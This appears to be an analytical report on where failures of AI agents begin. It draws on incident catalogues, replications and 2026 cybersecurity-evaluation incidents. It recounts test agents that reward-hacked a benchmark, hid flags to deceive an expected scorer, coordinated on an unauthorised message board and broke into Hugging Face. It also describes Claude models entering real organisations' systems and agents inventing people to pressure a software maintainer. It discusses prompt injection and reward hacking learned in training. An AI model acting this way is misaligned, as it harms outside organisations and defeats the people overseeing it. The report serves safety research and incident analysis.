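None of the four accidents clearly began in goal specification, and much of the reason is the competent-reader rule. People leave most of what they want unsaid because another person would know it. When an agent doesn't know it, the failure counts under this rule as a misreading by the agent rather than a flaw in the request.

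### What the catalogues count

Wang and colleagues also assembled a catalogue of incidents, which has the same name, ROGUE-AI, as the system that rebuilds the accidents. AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. Other agents compared each one with the most detailed source they could open and confirmed 244, often after correcting a date or a number. One report that failed this check had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation had found human error.

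The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm or served an attacker. Two language models from different companies read a summary of each incident and picked the best-fitting root cause, and a third model settled disagreements. The stages in the last column are this report's interpretation.

| Root cause | All incidents | Incidents with real-world harm | Likely run-time stage |
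|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction: the agent obeyed text from a web page, email or similar source | 82 | 2 | Planning, disputed |
| Unchecked authority: a high-impact step that people would normally have to approve | 27 | 21 | Planning, or no stage at all |
| Goal overreach: the agent left its scope to reach its goal | 27 | 10 | Planning |
| Wrong target: wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 | Mostly planning |
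| Instruction disregard: the agent broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 | Planning |
| Other causes | 30 | 9 | Mixed |

Untrusted instructions account for 41% of all the incidents but only 2 of the 72 that harmed somebody outside a test or demonstration. Most of the other incidents involving untrusted instructions are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. Similarly, 21 of the 27 cases of goal overreach come from AI companies' tests of their own models. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker.

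Forty of those 72 look like planning faults, labelled as a wrong target, goal overreach or a disregarded instruction. Adding the cases labelled unchecked authority raises the number to 61, but whether they belong is debatable. The labellers used that label only when no other fitted and the agent had done roughly what somebody asked, so it describes a missing approval step more than a mistake.

The catalogue can't show that planning faults outnumber the others, however, because its rules keep most of the others from being counted. It excludes incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure, which would include many execution faults, and it has no category for a bad request. If a report named several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, which is nearly the opposite of looking for the first fault. Deleting the wrong database therefore counted as "wrong target"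 even if the task had been unclear.

The labels are reasonably consistent but not exact. One author checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label. When a model labelled the 72 real-world incidents again without access to the first labels, it gave the same root cause for 55 of them.

The replications provide some evidence of faulty requests. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions in which a model had caused harm, went back to the first harmful step and let the model choose again with one thing changed. In 63 sessions, removing the request for that step, or the pressure behind it, at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning at either of two points had the same effect, which suggests that the agent had not seen the danger. Some sessions appear in both groups. A user who asks for a step without knowing that it is dangerous has arguably given a bad goal, though the result would fall under a different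 category in the catalogue.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records from 2022 to 2026. One curator assigned the labels and a second person checked them all. The second person could see the curator's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently.

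The registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. Those 87 make up 47% of the 184 records with real harm, compared with 86% in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Much of the gap is probably because the registry also covers robots and other physical machines, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on a model's output. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their figures as failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. The same warning applies to the growth in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, where incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more prone to accidents, but people also used them more and journalists had learned to look for such stories.

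*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reports that 82% of documented failures of agents in production involved more than one layer. Its layers are the single agent, groups of agents, people working with agents, and the whole fleet that a company operates. The PocketOS accident fits this, because it combined an agent's guess with a person's badly chosen token. But the layers describe the scale of a problem, so the figure doesn't show which layer failed first. The researchers also use the figure to support their own four-layer framework, and someone reading generously will find a second layer in almost any accident.

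### Whose goal does an injected instruction serve?

In prompt injection, an agent reads a web page, an email or a document and obeys instructions that somebody has planted there. The agent then pursues a goal that its user never set. Prompt injection accounts for 82 of the 199 incidents, so any count of failures by stage depends on whether it counts as a failure of the goal, the plan or the execution.

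There is a good case for classing accidents caused by planted text as failures of goal specification, because the text tells the agent what to achieve. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. OpenAI lists obeying malicious instructions under "misaligned goals".

The argument for placing the fault in planning is that the user's request was complete and correct. Someone who asks a human assistant to summarise an email does not expect the assistant to carry out instructions in it. The agent was supposed to treat the text as information about the world but misread it as a command. Similarly, in the Flash Crash dispute, a trading program that took the false orders for real supply would have had a planning fault.

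Others would reject both labels and blame whoever set up the agent. If models can't reliably distinguish an instruction from a quotation, then connecting one to an inbox and a payment system without an independent check leaves out a necessary safeguard.

Planning seems to explain these accidents better than the goal or the execution does. A missing check can explain why nobody stopped the agent, but not why it attempted the harmful action. The results of the replications also depend heavily on how well the model understands its situation. In the replications of untrusted instructions, every model received the same requests and planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. If the fault lay in the goal the agents were given, the models would probably have failed at more similar rates.

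The failure should be labeled differently when the user really has delegated authority. Someone who writes "do whatever the customer's message asks" has set a goal that includes the attacker's, and a competent person given that instruction might also do what the attacker asks. If the agent makes a sensible request and a malicious tool secretly does something else, the failure is in execution.

### Too much permission or too little judgement?

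Many engineers would object to calling any of these accidents a planning fault. They expect an agent to choose badly sometimes, and would blame whoever gave it access to a production database. Jarmak (2026) makes this argument in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* about an incident in which an agent could reach both live data and backups. Jarmak points out that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of the agent's capabilities.

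The accidents strongly support this reading. Replit's agent had access to production systems, the PocketOS token gave access to the whole account, and Shumer's agent ran without a sandbox. In each case, correcting the flaw would have prevented the harm or kept it small, whatever the agent decided.

The replications also seem to support it, though less strongly than they first appear to. Across 108 replications, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and in at most 1% of the control sessions, which lacked the hazard. But Wang and colleagues designed the controls so that even a reckless agent could do no damage. The comparison therefore shows that the hazard was necessary for the harm, but it doesn't show whether the agent's choice was reasonable. Wang and colleagues also found that differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm and differences between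 models only 2%. However, they compared five fairly recent models on a set that included 51 replications in which none of the five caused any harm.

A better test of judgement keeps the permissions fixed and changes what the agent knows. Wang and colleagues did this with replications in which each model had usually failed, causing harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. After each tool's output, they added a note warning of the danger and its consequence, such as the tests erasing the production database. Harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. A neutral note of the same length made little difference, and repeating the user's rule still left harm at 67% to 80%.

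So the same agent with the same permissions often chose well once it understood the danger. This supports the second reading, that the failure starts with the agent's judgement, but it also suggests that "judgement" covers several different problems. Some agents lacked a fact they needed, but in 42 of the 208 harmful sessions the model already had the information about the danger, and no change to the text made it stop reliably. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of those 42 sessions.

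In some cases, blaming the agent seems harsh. Apple's iCloud can leave small placeholders on a computer in place of files it stores elsewhere. One agent, asked to reorganise a user's documents, copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues gave a version of this task to two commercial coding agents, and both lost the files in every session. The placeholders passed the check the user had supplied, so a careful person might have lost the files too.

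The two readings mostly answer different questions, since judgement explains why the agent took the harmful step and permissions explain why nothing stopped it. Both pass the counterfactual test, so the choice of a first fault depends on what people intended. Someone who knowingly gives an agent full access has taken a risk, but the system departs from what anyone intended only when the agent deletes the wrong thing. The PocketOS token is an exception, because its owner never meant it to give so much access.

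There is the same disagreement about an outage at Amazon. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 PC Gamer headline about reports that an AI coding tool caused an AWS outage in 2025 by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". The headline gives Amazon's explanation as "misconfigured access controls", and the company published a reply denying that its coding bot, Kiro, had taken down AWS. (The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 had a different cause.) When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the reported deletion, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 sessions. This is only weak evidence that the original tool was not at fault, because the reports describe the harmful command but very little of the session that led to it.

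The reports and Amazon's explanation could both be true. A tool may have chosen to delete the environment, and faulty access controls may have allowed it to. Without that session's records, we can't tell whether the outage started in the goal, the plan or the execution. But if the tool did make that choice, the access controls explain only why it wasn't stopped, not why it chose to delete anything.

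## Where did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test start?

Between January and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack those organisations. Investigators had long records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote, evidence of a kind that is missing for the Amazon outage.

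The agents chose badly in every case, but their choice was not always the first thing to go wrong. OpenAI's incident probably started in goal specification, because training had rewarded cheating. Anthropic's four incidents started with prompts that misdescribed the test, which also counts as a goal specification failure, though this is less certain. Only a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute seems to have started in planning.

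### A test that many agents could not pass

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task describes a software flaw, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not plan to release. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

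On 8 July agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal service for software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they reached parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

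The route from a test to an attack on another company is a strange one:

1. Many tasks had no permitted solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the named flaw is useless for 30% to 40% of the target programs. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.
2. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research with the same title, writes that they had a universal cheat within four hours. It gave them the correct flag for any task.
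3. They held the flags back. Their instructions threatened to fail any agent that used another method, and ExploitGym's published description led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of their work. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the flag alone would have earned full marks.
4. The agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected. By METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how it worked.

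The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Time may explain part of the gap, because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

### Habits from training

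Unsolvable tasks explain why the agents looked for another way, but not why they didn't give up, as students usually do on an unsolvable exam question. OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automatic grader rewards the successful attempts.

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the copy. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent took control of its computer, changed the time and earned a reward. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious ones increased sharply.

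These are faults in the grading rules, and therefore in goal specification. OpenAI wanted agents to do the tasks as designed, but its graders rewarded the result regardless of how an agent got it.

OpenAI's review shows that these habits grew during training, but not that the July attack depended on them. METR can't determine whether it did, because the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose. The best experimental evidence comes from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, which built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran it on eight of its production models. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward-hack did so in 38% of runs. The simulation made the technical steps easy, and the model was not OpenAI's. Still, the experiment compared models with different training in the same situation,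 which OpenAI's review could not do.

On the lifecycle scale, the fault probably entered while OpenAI was building the model. In July it acted as a planning fault. The instructions named the one flaw that agents could use, and a competent person would have understood them. The agents apparently understood them too, since METR found that agents discussed this limit at length and recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside it.

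### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR's version fits the order of events better. Agents that could already work out any flag had little reason to steal one, and many were sure their task had no legitimate solution.

But METR's evidence on motives depends partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to the model. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was.

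By keeping answers out of reach, OpenAI could prevent a repeat if the agents were after answers, but not if they were trying to get past a scorer. Their false belief that the scorer would check their method passes the counterfactual test, because without it they would probably have handed in their flags and stopped. But telling agents that nobody is checking is hardly a repair, so an element can pass the test and still be the wrong thing to fix.

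Reward-seeking does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to help other agents, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, which METR attributes partly to a general inclination to help their peers. OpenAI believes agents learned to use improvised channels by generalising from training with an official teamwork tool. If so, some of the behaviour was a side effect of rewards that had worked as intended.

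OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the affected service, blocked the weakness agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant.

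Different instructions might also have helped. In a later experiment, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the prompt and surrounding software that its customers get, and the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than 99%. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and because it changed the prompt and the software together, the effect of the wording alone is unknown.

### Four tests with the wrong description

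OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden flag. An outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises.

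According to every prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack, an omission that would have done little harm in a sealed network.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to stop the exercise, but the stop command did not work because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outside organisation's machine.
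- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag. It came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
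- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, decided that the internet was a replica and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In at least two of the four break-ins, the exercise had become impossible by the time the model turned to other systems, much like the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym.

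### From a faulty test to faulty reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. The prompts ruled out internet access, so the models took real systems to be part of the exercise, arguably with good reason. Anthropic also thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. By that account, the failures started in goal specification.

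In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it had been a mistake to rely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but it added two faults in the models, both of them in planning. The models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

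Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The copies had an easier task, because they were answering a direct question and saw none of the earlier context, so they presumably had not read that the exercise was cut off from the internet.

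Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers shortly after it committed itself to publishing the package, but in close to zero by the time it published. The prompt had not changed in between, and the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The false prompt cannot explain that decline by itself, but a bias towards finishing what the model had started can.

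### Editing the record and running it again

Anthropic then tested the possible causes by resampling, much as Wang and colleagues did with their reconstructed accidents. It edited the record of an incident at a chosen moment and let the model continue from there many times, which nobody can do with a stock market crash. If an edit stops the harmful action, the model probably lacked what the edit supplied.

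| Model and change to the record | What the model then did |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real | Wrote far more often that they might be real (88%, up from 11%), but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5, plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
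| Mythos 5, reminder of the permitted scope | Stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7, no change | Went on to access the real company's systems in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7, proof that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, banner refusing access | 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7, operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
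| Research model, no change | Stopped within ten turns in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model, permitted way to give up | Gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone |

Better evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation but barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Lack of information was therefore not the main problem, which supports the September diagnosis. The model was not wholly indifferent to real harm, though, since an unambiguous statement did keep it from publishing the package as planned.

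Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already recognised that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It mostly backed off when it saw that it had no permission, which fits the July view that an incomplete prompt led to the break-in. But Opus 4.7 could have noticed the gap itself. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time, without needing any new facts, that it had no permission.

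In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models it had identified by then, stopped without prompting. The reruns suggest that it stopped mostly by luck.

Anthropic has not rerun the Opus 4.6 incident. But Opus 4.6 kept trying to give up, and the research model was also ready to quit, so a working stop command would very likely have prevented the break-in. The command's failure was an execution fault, because the model made the right choice and the harness did not carry it out.

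The reruns are seriously limited as evidence of where a failure started because they begin in the middle, after the model has settled on a course. They show why it kept going better than why it started. The scope reminder's fading effect suggests that a model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction within a few turns. Anthropic also used AI models to grade the results, and it trusts the differences between conditions more than the exact rates.

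Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that start from the beginning and can only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Stating a scope evidently restrained Mythos 5 less than Anthropic had expected in July. These rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also did severe harm only when they described some part of the situation as fake, which this time was true.

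Anthropic also looked for an origin in training but found no single one. Unlike the cheating at OpenAI, biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. But Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which its staff found more usable, and now thinks it was a mistake to leave out that training. In a later comparison, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, and the released model averaged 4.1. The decision may have made the incident more likely, but it was deliberate, so it does not count as a first fault.

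### When the internet was open on purpose

In Anthropic's incidents, the effect of the models' judgement is hard to separate from the effect of the false description of the test. A case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helps separate the two because AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute compared seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

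AISI lists several causes. The agents were persistent, and nobody had told them to limit their internet use or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its rules. That is a goal specification fault, but it doesn't explain the whole case, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

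The missing rule against deception is not a goal fault under the competent-reader rule, because a professional tester solving a puzzle would not need to be told to leave strangers alone. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If they thought the maintainer was fictional, they misread their situation, which is also a planning fault.

Anthropic's records also suggest that an open connection is not enough to cause a break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions other misconfigured test environments where models used the misconfigurations but did not compromise any outside system.

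More cases followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on protected data and on its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

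Anthropic withholds many details to protect the organisations, so any classification is tentative. Working around a restriction looks like a planning fault, because the restriction shows that somebody wanted to limit access. The form is harder to classify, because the person who set the task may have asked for something unsafe on a live site.

### Which stages pass the counterfactual test?

All of these incidents required an open route to the internet, but an open route by itself is a missing safeguard and belongs under the fourth question. In Anthropic's tests, the open route also made the prompts false. A false prompt counts here as a failure of goal specification, because the prompt sets the bounds of the exercise. It could also count as a planning failure, as could Gemini 5's wrong figure for the Earth's rotation.

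The prompts had two defects, and the reruns suggest that these affected the models differently. Mythos 5 would probably have behaved better if the prompt had stated that the internet was real, while Opus 4.7 needed a prompt that specified what it had permission to attack.

| Incident | First fault (run-time stage) | Other stages that pass the test | Trigger | What let it grow | What could have caught it |
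|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Rewards for cheating in training (goal specification, probable) | Planning | Tasks with no permitted solution | Message board shared by 1,200 agents | Stopping the tests after the June alert |
| Early Opus 4.6 | False prompt (goal specification) | Planning and execution | Target became unreachable | Failed stop command | A trial of the stop command |
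| Opus 4.7 | Prompt without a scope (goal specification) | Planning | Real company with a similar name | No live monitoring | A list of permitted systems |
| Mythos 5 | False prompt (goal specification, less certain) | Planning | Contact with the real internet | Public distribution of the package | A check of the network before the test |
| Anthropic's research model | False prompt (goal specification) | Planning | Automatic shutdown of the target | No permitted way to give up | An exit that carried no penalty |
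| AISI | Decision to target real people (planning) | Goal specification, in some runs at most | A hard task | Open internet without live monitoring | Limits on what agents could reach |

Planning passes in every row, but this was almost inevitable, because none of the break-ins would have happened if the agent had declined to attack, whatever else had gone wrong.

On the same task in AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Unless Mythos 5 happened to get most of the badly configured prompts, the task can't explain that difference, so at least part of the fault lay in how Mythos 5 chose its actions.

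## How reliably can anyone say where a failure started?

Investigators can often show that a particular fault was necessary for an accident. They find it harder to agree on which fault came first, and some safety researchers think it is a mistake to ask. Every classification so far of an outage, a trading loss or an agent accident has relied on the assumption that one fault came first.

The best evidence on how often people and automated methods correctly identify where a failure started comes from small failures of AI agents, because researchers can restore the system and run it again. Even in these cases, people with complete records sometimes disagree about the exact step, and automated methods usually miss it on long runs.

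### The case against a single starting point

The best-known objection to tracing a failure to a single cause is *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), by Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied medical accidents. Hospitals, power grids and similar systems have so many layers of protection that one fault seldom gets through them all. They always contain some faults and keep working despite them. An accident happens when several small faults combine, none of them enough to cause it alone. Cook concludes that naming a "root cause" is fundamentally wrong, and that people do it mainly because they want something specific to blame.

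Citigroup's $444 billion order fits this description, since the typing error did its damage only because several safeguards were also broken or missing.

Investigators can trace any chain of events further back, so they have to decide where to stop. In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that they stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems to explain the rest, or when they reach something they know how to fix. Where they stop therefore depends on the investigator as much as on the accident.

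Investigators in the earlier cases also settled on causes they could act on. AWS traced the DynamoDB outage to an age check that its engineers could rewrite. The SEC traced Knight's losses to a lack of controls that its rule required. Both could be right about the facts, but another investigator might have stopped at a different cause.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of events. Safety depends on constraints, such as "no trader can sell more than the desk could plausibly want to sell", which software, staff, managers and regulators all help to enforce. An investigator should ask which constraint failed and why nobody at any level enforced it. Leveson also points out that every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls. The power controller in Google's London data centre used a model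 that omitted the circuit breaker, so it could do harm even if no part was broken.

Leveson's approach would treat the missing limit as central to the Citigroup case, whereas the four questions used here put it in a separate column. The two methods would give different counts of causes for the same events.

Her work also points to the hardest cases for the idea of a first fault, in which every component does what its designers wanted and every decision is deliberate. Citigroup, for example, had a good reason to loosen a price control in March 2020, because markets were volatile. An accident made up entirely of such decisions, as the Flash Crash may have been, would have no first fault, since nothing departed from anyone's intentions.

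### Judging after the fact

People judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings, told others none, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who had heard none did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

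The severity of an outcome can strongly affect how professionals judge the decisions that led to it. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Some read that the harm was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical account in which it was permanent. The share of "appropriate care" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

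Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and most thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants were told that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

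Hindsight makes it hard to answer the last of the four questions, what could have caught the fault, because almost any check looks obvious afterwards. It also weakens the conclusion that an AI agent's failure started in the plan. That conclusion often depends on whether a competent person would have understood the instruction, and the people judging this already know that the agent deleted a database. A fairer test would give engineers the same instruction and context without the outcome and ask what they would do. None of the accident reports describes such a test.

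### What a counterfactual question can still settle

These objections leave the counterfactual test mostly intact. An accident, as Cook describes it, requires several faults that are each necessary and only together sufficient, and the test is designed to find such faults. Rasmussen's stopping points influence which questions investigators ask, but not the answers. For example, DynamoDB would almost certainly have kept its addresses if the Enactor had checked the plan's age again just before each update, regardless of who investigates.

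Even so, picking the first fault from the list of causes requires evidence of what people intended, and that evidence is often thin. "The earliest departure from what was intended" is also a stopping point of the kind Rasmussen described. It is useful because it separates bad goals from bad plans and bad execution, but accidents have no natural beginning for analysts to find. The first fault may be no more important than the second or third.

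Confidence in the answers also varies with the system. Engineers can read the code that caused a race condition and predict what a different version would have done, but nobody can rerun a stock market to test an explanation of a crash. AI agents fall in between, because their records are unusually complete but the same agent may act differently the next time.

### Finding the decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published Who&When, a dataset for testing how well AI models can find the first error in a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents, with labels for the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best method they tried named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

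Later researchers have defined the decisive step in several ways. In Who&When, it is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. *AgentRx* uses the earliest failure from which the agents do not recover. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

One run from Who&When shows how much the definition matters:

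1. A team of agents had to find and compare time spans in research papers. At step 3, the agent that browses the web could not reliably open the documents. Who&When's labellers marked this as the decisive error.
2. The coordinating agent noticed that information was missing and passed the work to another agent that handles files.
3. The second agent downloaded a file. At step 33 it tried to open a file that did not exist, at a location it had made up.
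4. The team never recovered, so the AgentRx labellers chose step 33.

The team would probably have succeeded if the browsing agent had opened the papers at step 3, and might have succeeded if the file agent had used the right location at step 33, so either step can be defended as the start of the failure. The choice also affects which run-time stage gets the blame, since failing to open a document looks like an execution fault, while acting on an invented location is a planning fault. It is similarly hard to say where the deletion of Grigorev's course platform started, because Grigorev caught the first mistake before a second one did the damage.

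The answer can also depend on how a definition treats missed checks. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a fact-checking agent misses the error two steps later. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. The invented fact would be the decisive error under the definition in Who&When.

People who share a definition agree fairly well on where a failure started. Three AgentRx annotators independently labelled the same 30 runs and scored 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a similar measure, Chen and colleagues report first-round agreement of 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

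Automated methods have improved since 2025. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows errors along those links.

| Failed runs | Number | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Best of 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 184 | DeFA | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, three agent systems | 220 | Reading the full record | 30.3% |
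| Chen and colleagues, three agent systems | 220 | Full record and replay | 33.3% |
| AgentRx, cloud incidents (median 3 steps) | 42 | AgentRx | 82.5% |
| AgentRx, retail customer service (median 36 steps) | 39 | AgentRx | 42.7% |
| AgentRx, web and file tasks (median 33 steps) | 44 | AgentRx | 36.4% |

Failures are much harder to trace in long runs. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of the Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps. It found the step in 80.3% of 300 runs from *Who&When Pro* (2026), which built each run by replaying the start of a successful one and then inserting an error at a known step. But those runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps across the whole dataset, so their length, rather than the planted errors, may explain the higher score.

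Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failures with much longer records, whose median length was 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Models tended to settle on a plausible explanation before reading all the evidence, much as Rasmussen said people do. Prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its diagnosis and look for unread evidence raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608, on a measure where 1 means no errors or omissions.

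### Failures without a decisive step

Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents. They replayed each run to find the first change to the database that made the correct result impossible to reach. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task.

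When an agent gives up, labellers usually follow a convention of marking the step where it stopped as the start of the failure. So on several sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time without using anything in the run's record. The rule's accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replaying the run could confirm which step was decisive. High accuracy against such labels can therefore reflect the convention more than skill at diagnosis.

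The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranged from 0% to 87.4%, depending on the agent and the task. Giving up too early can still be a planning fault, but exactly where it occurred depends on when someone thinks the agent should have carried on.

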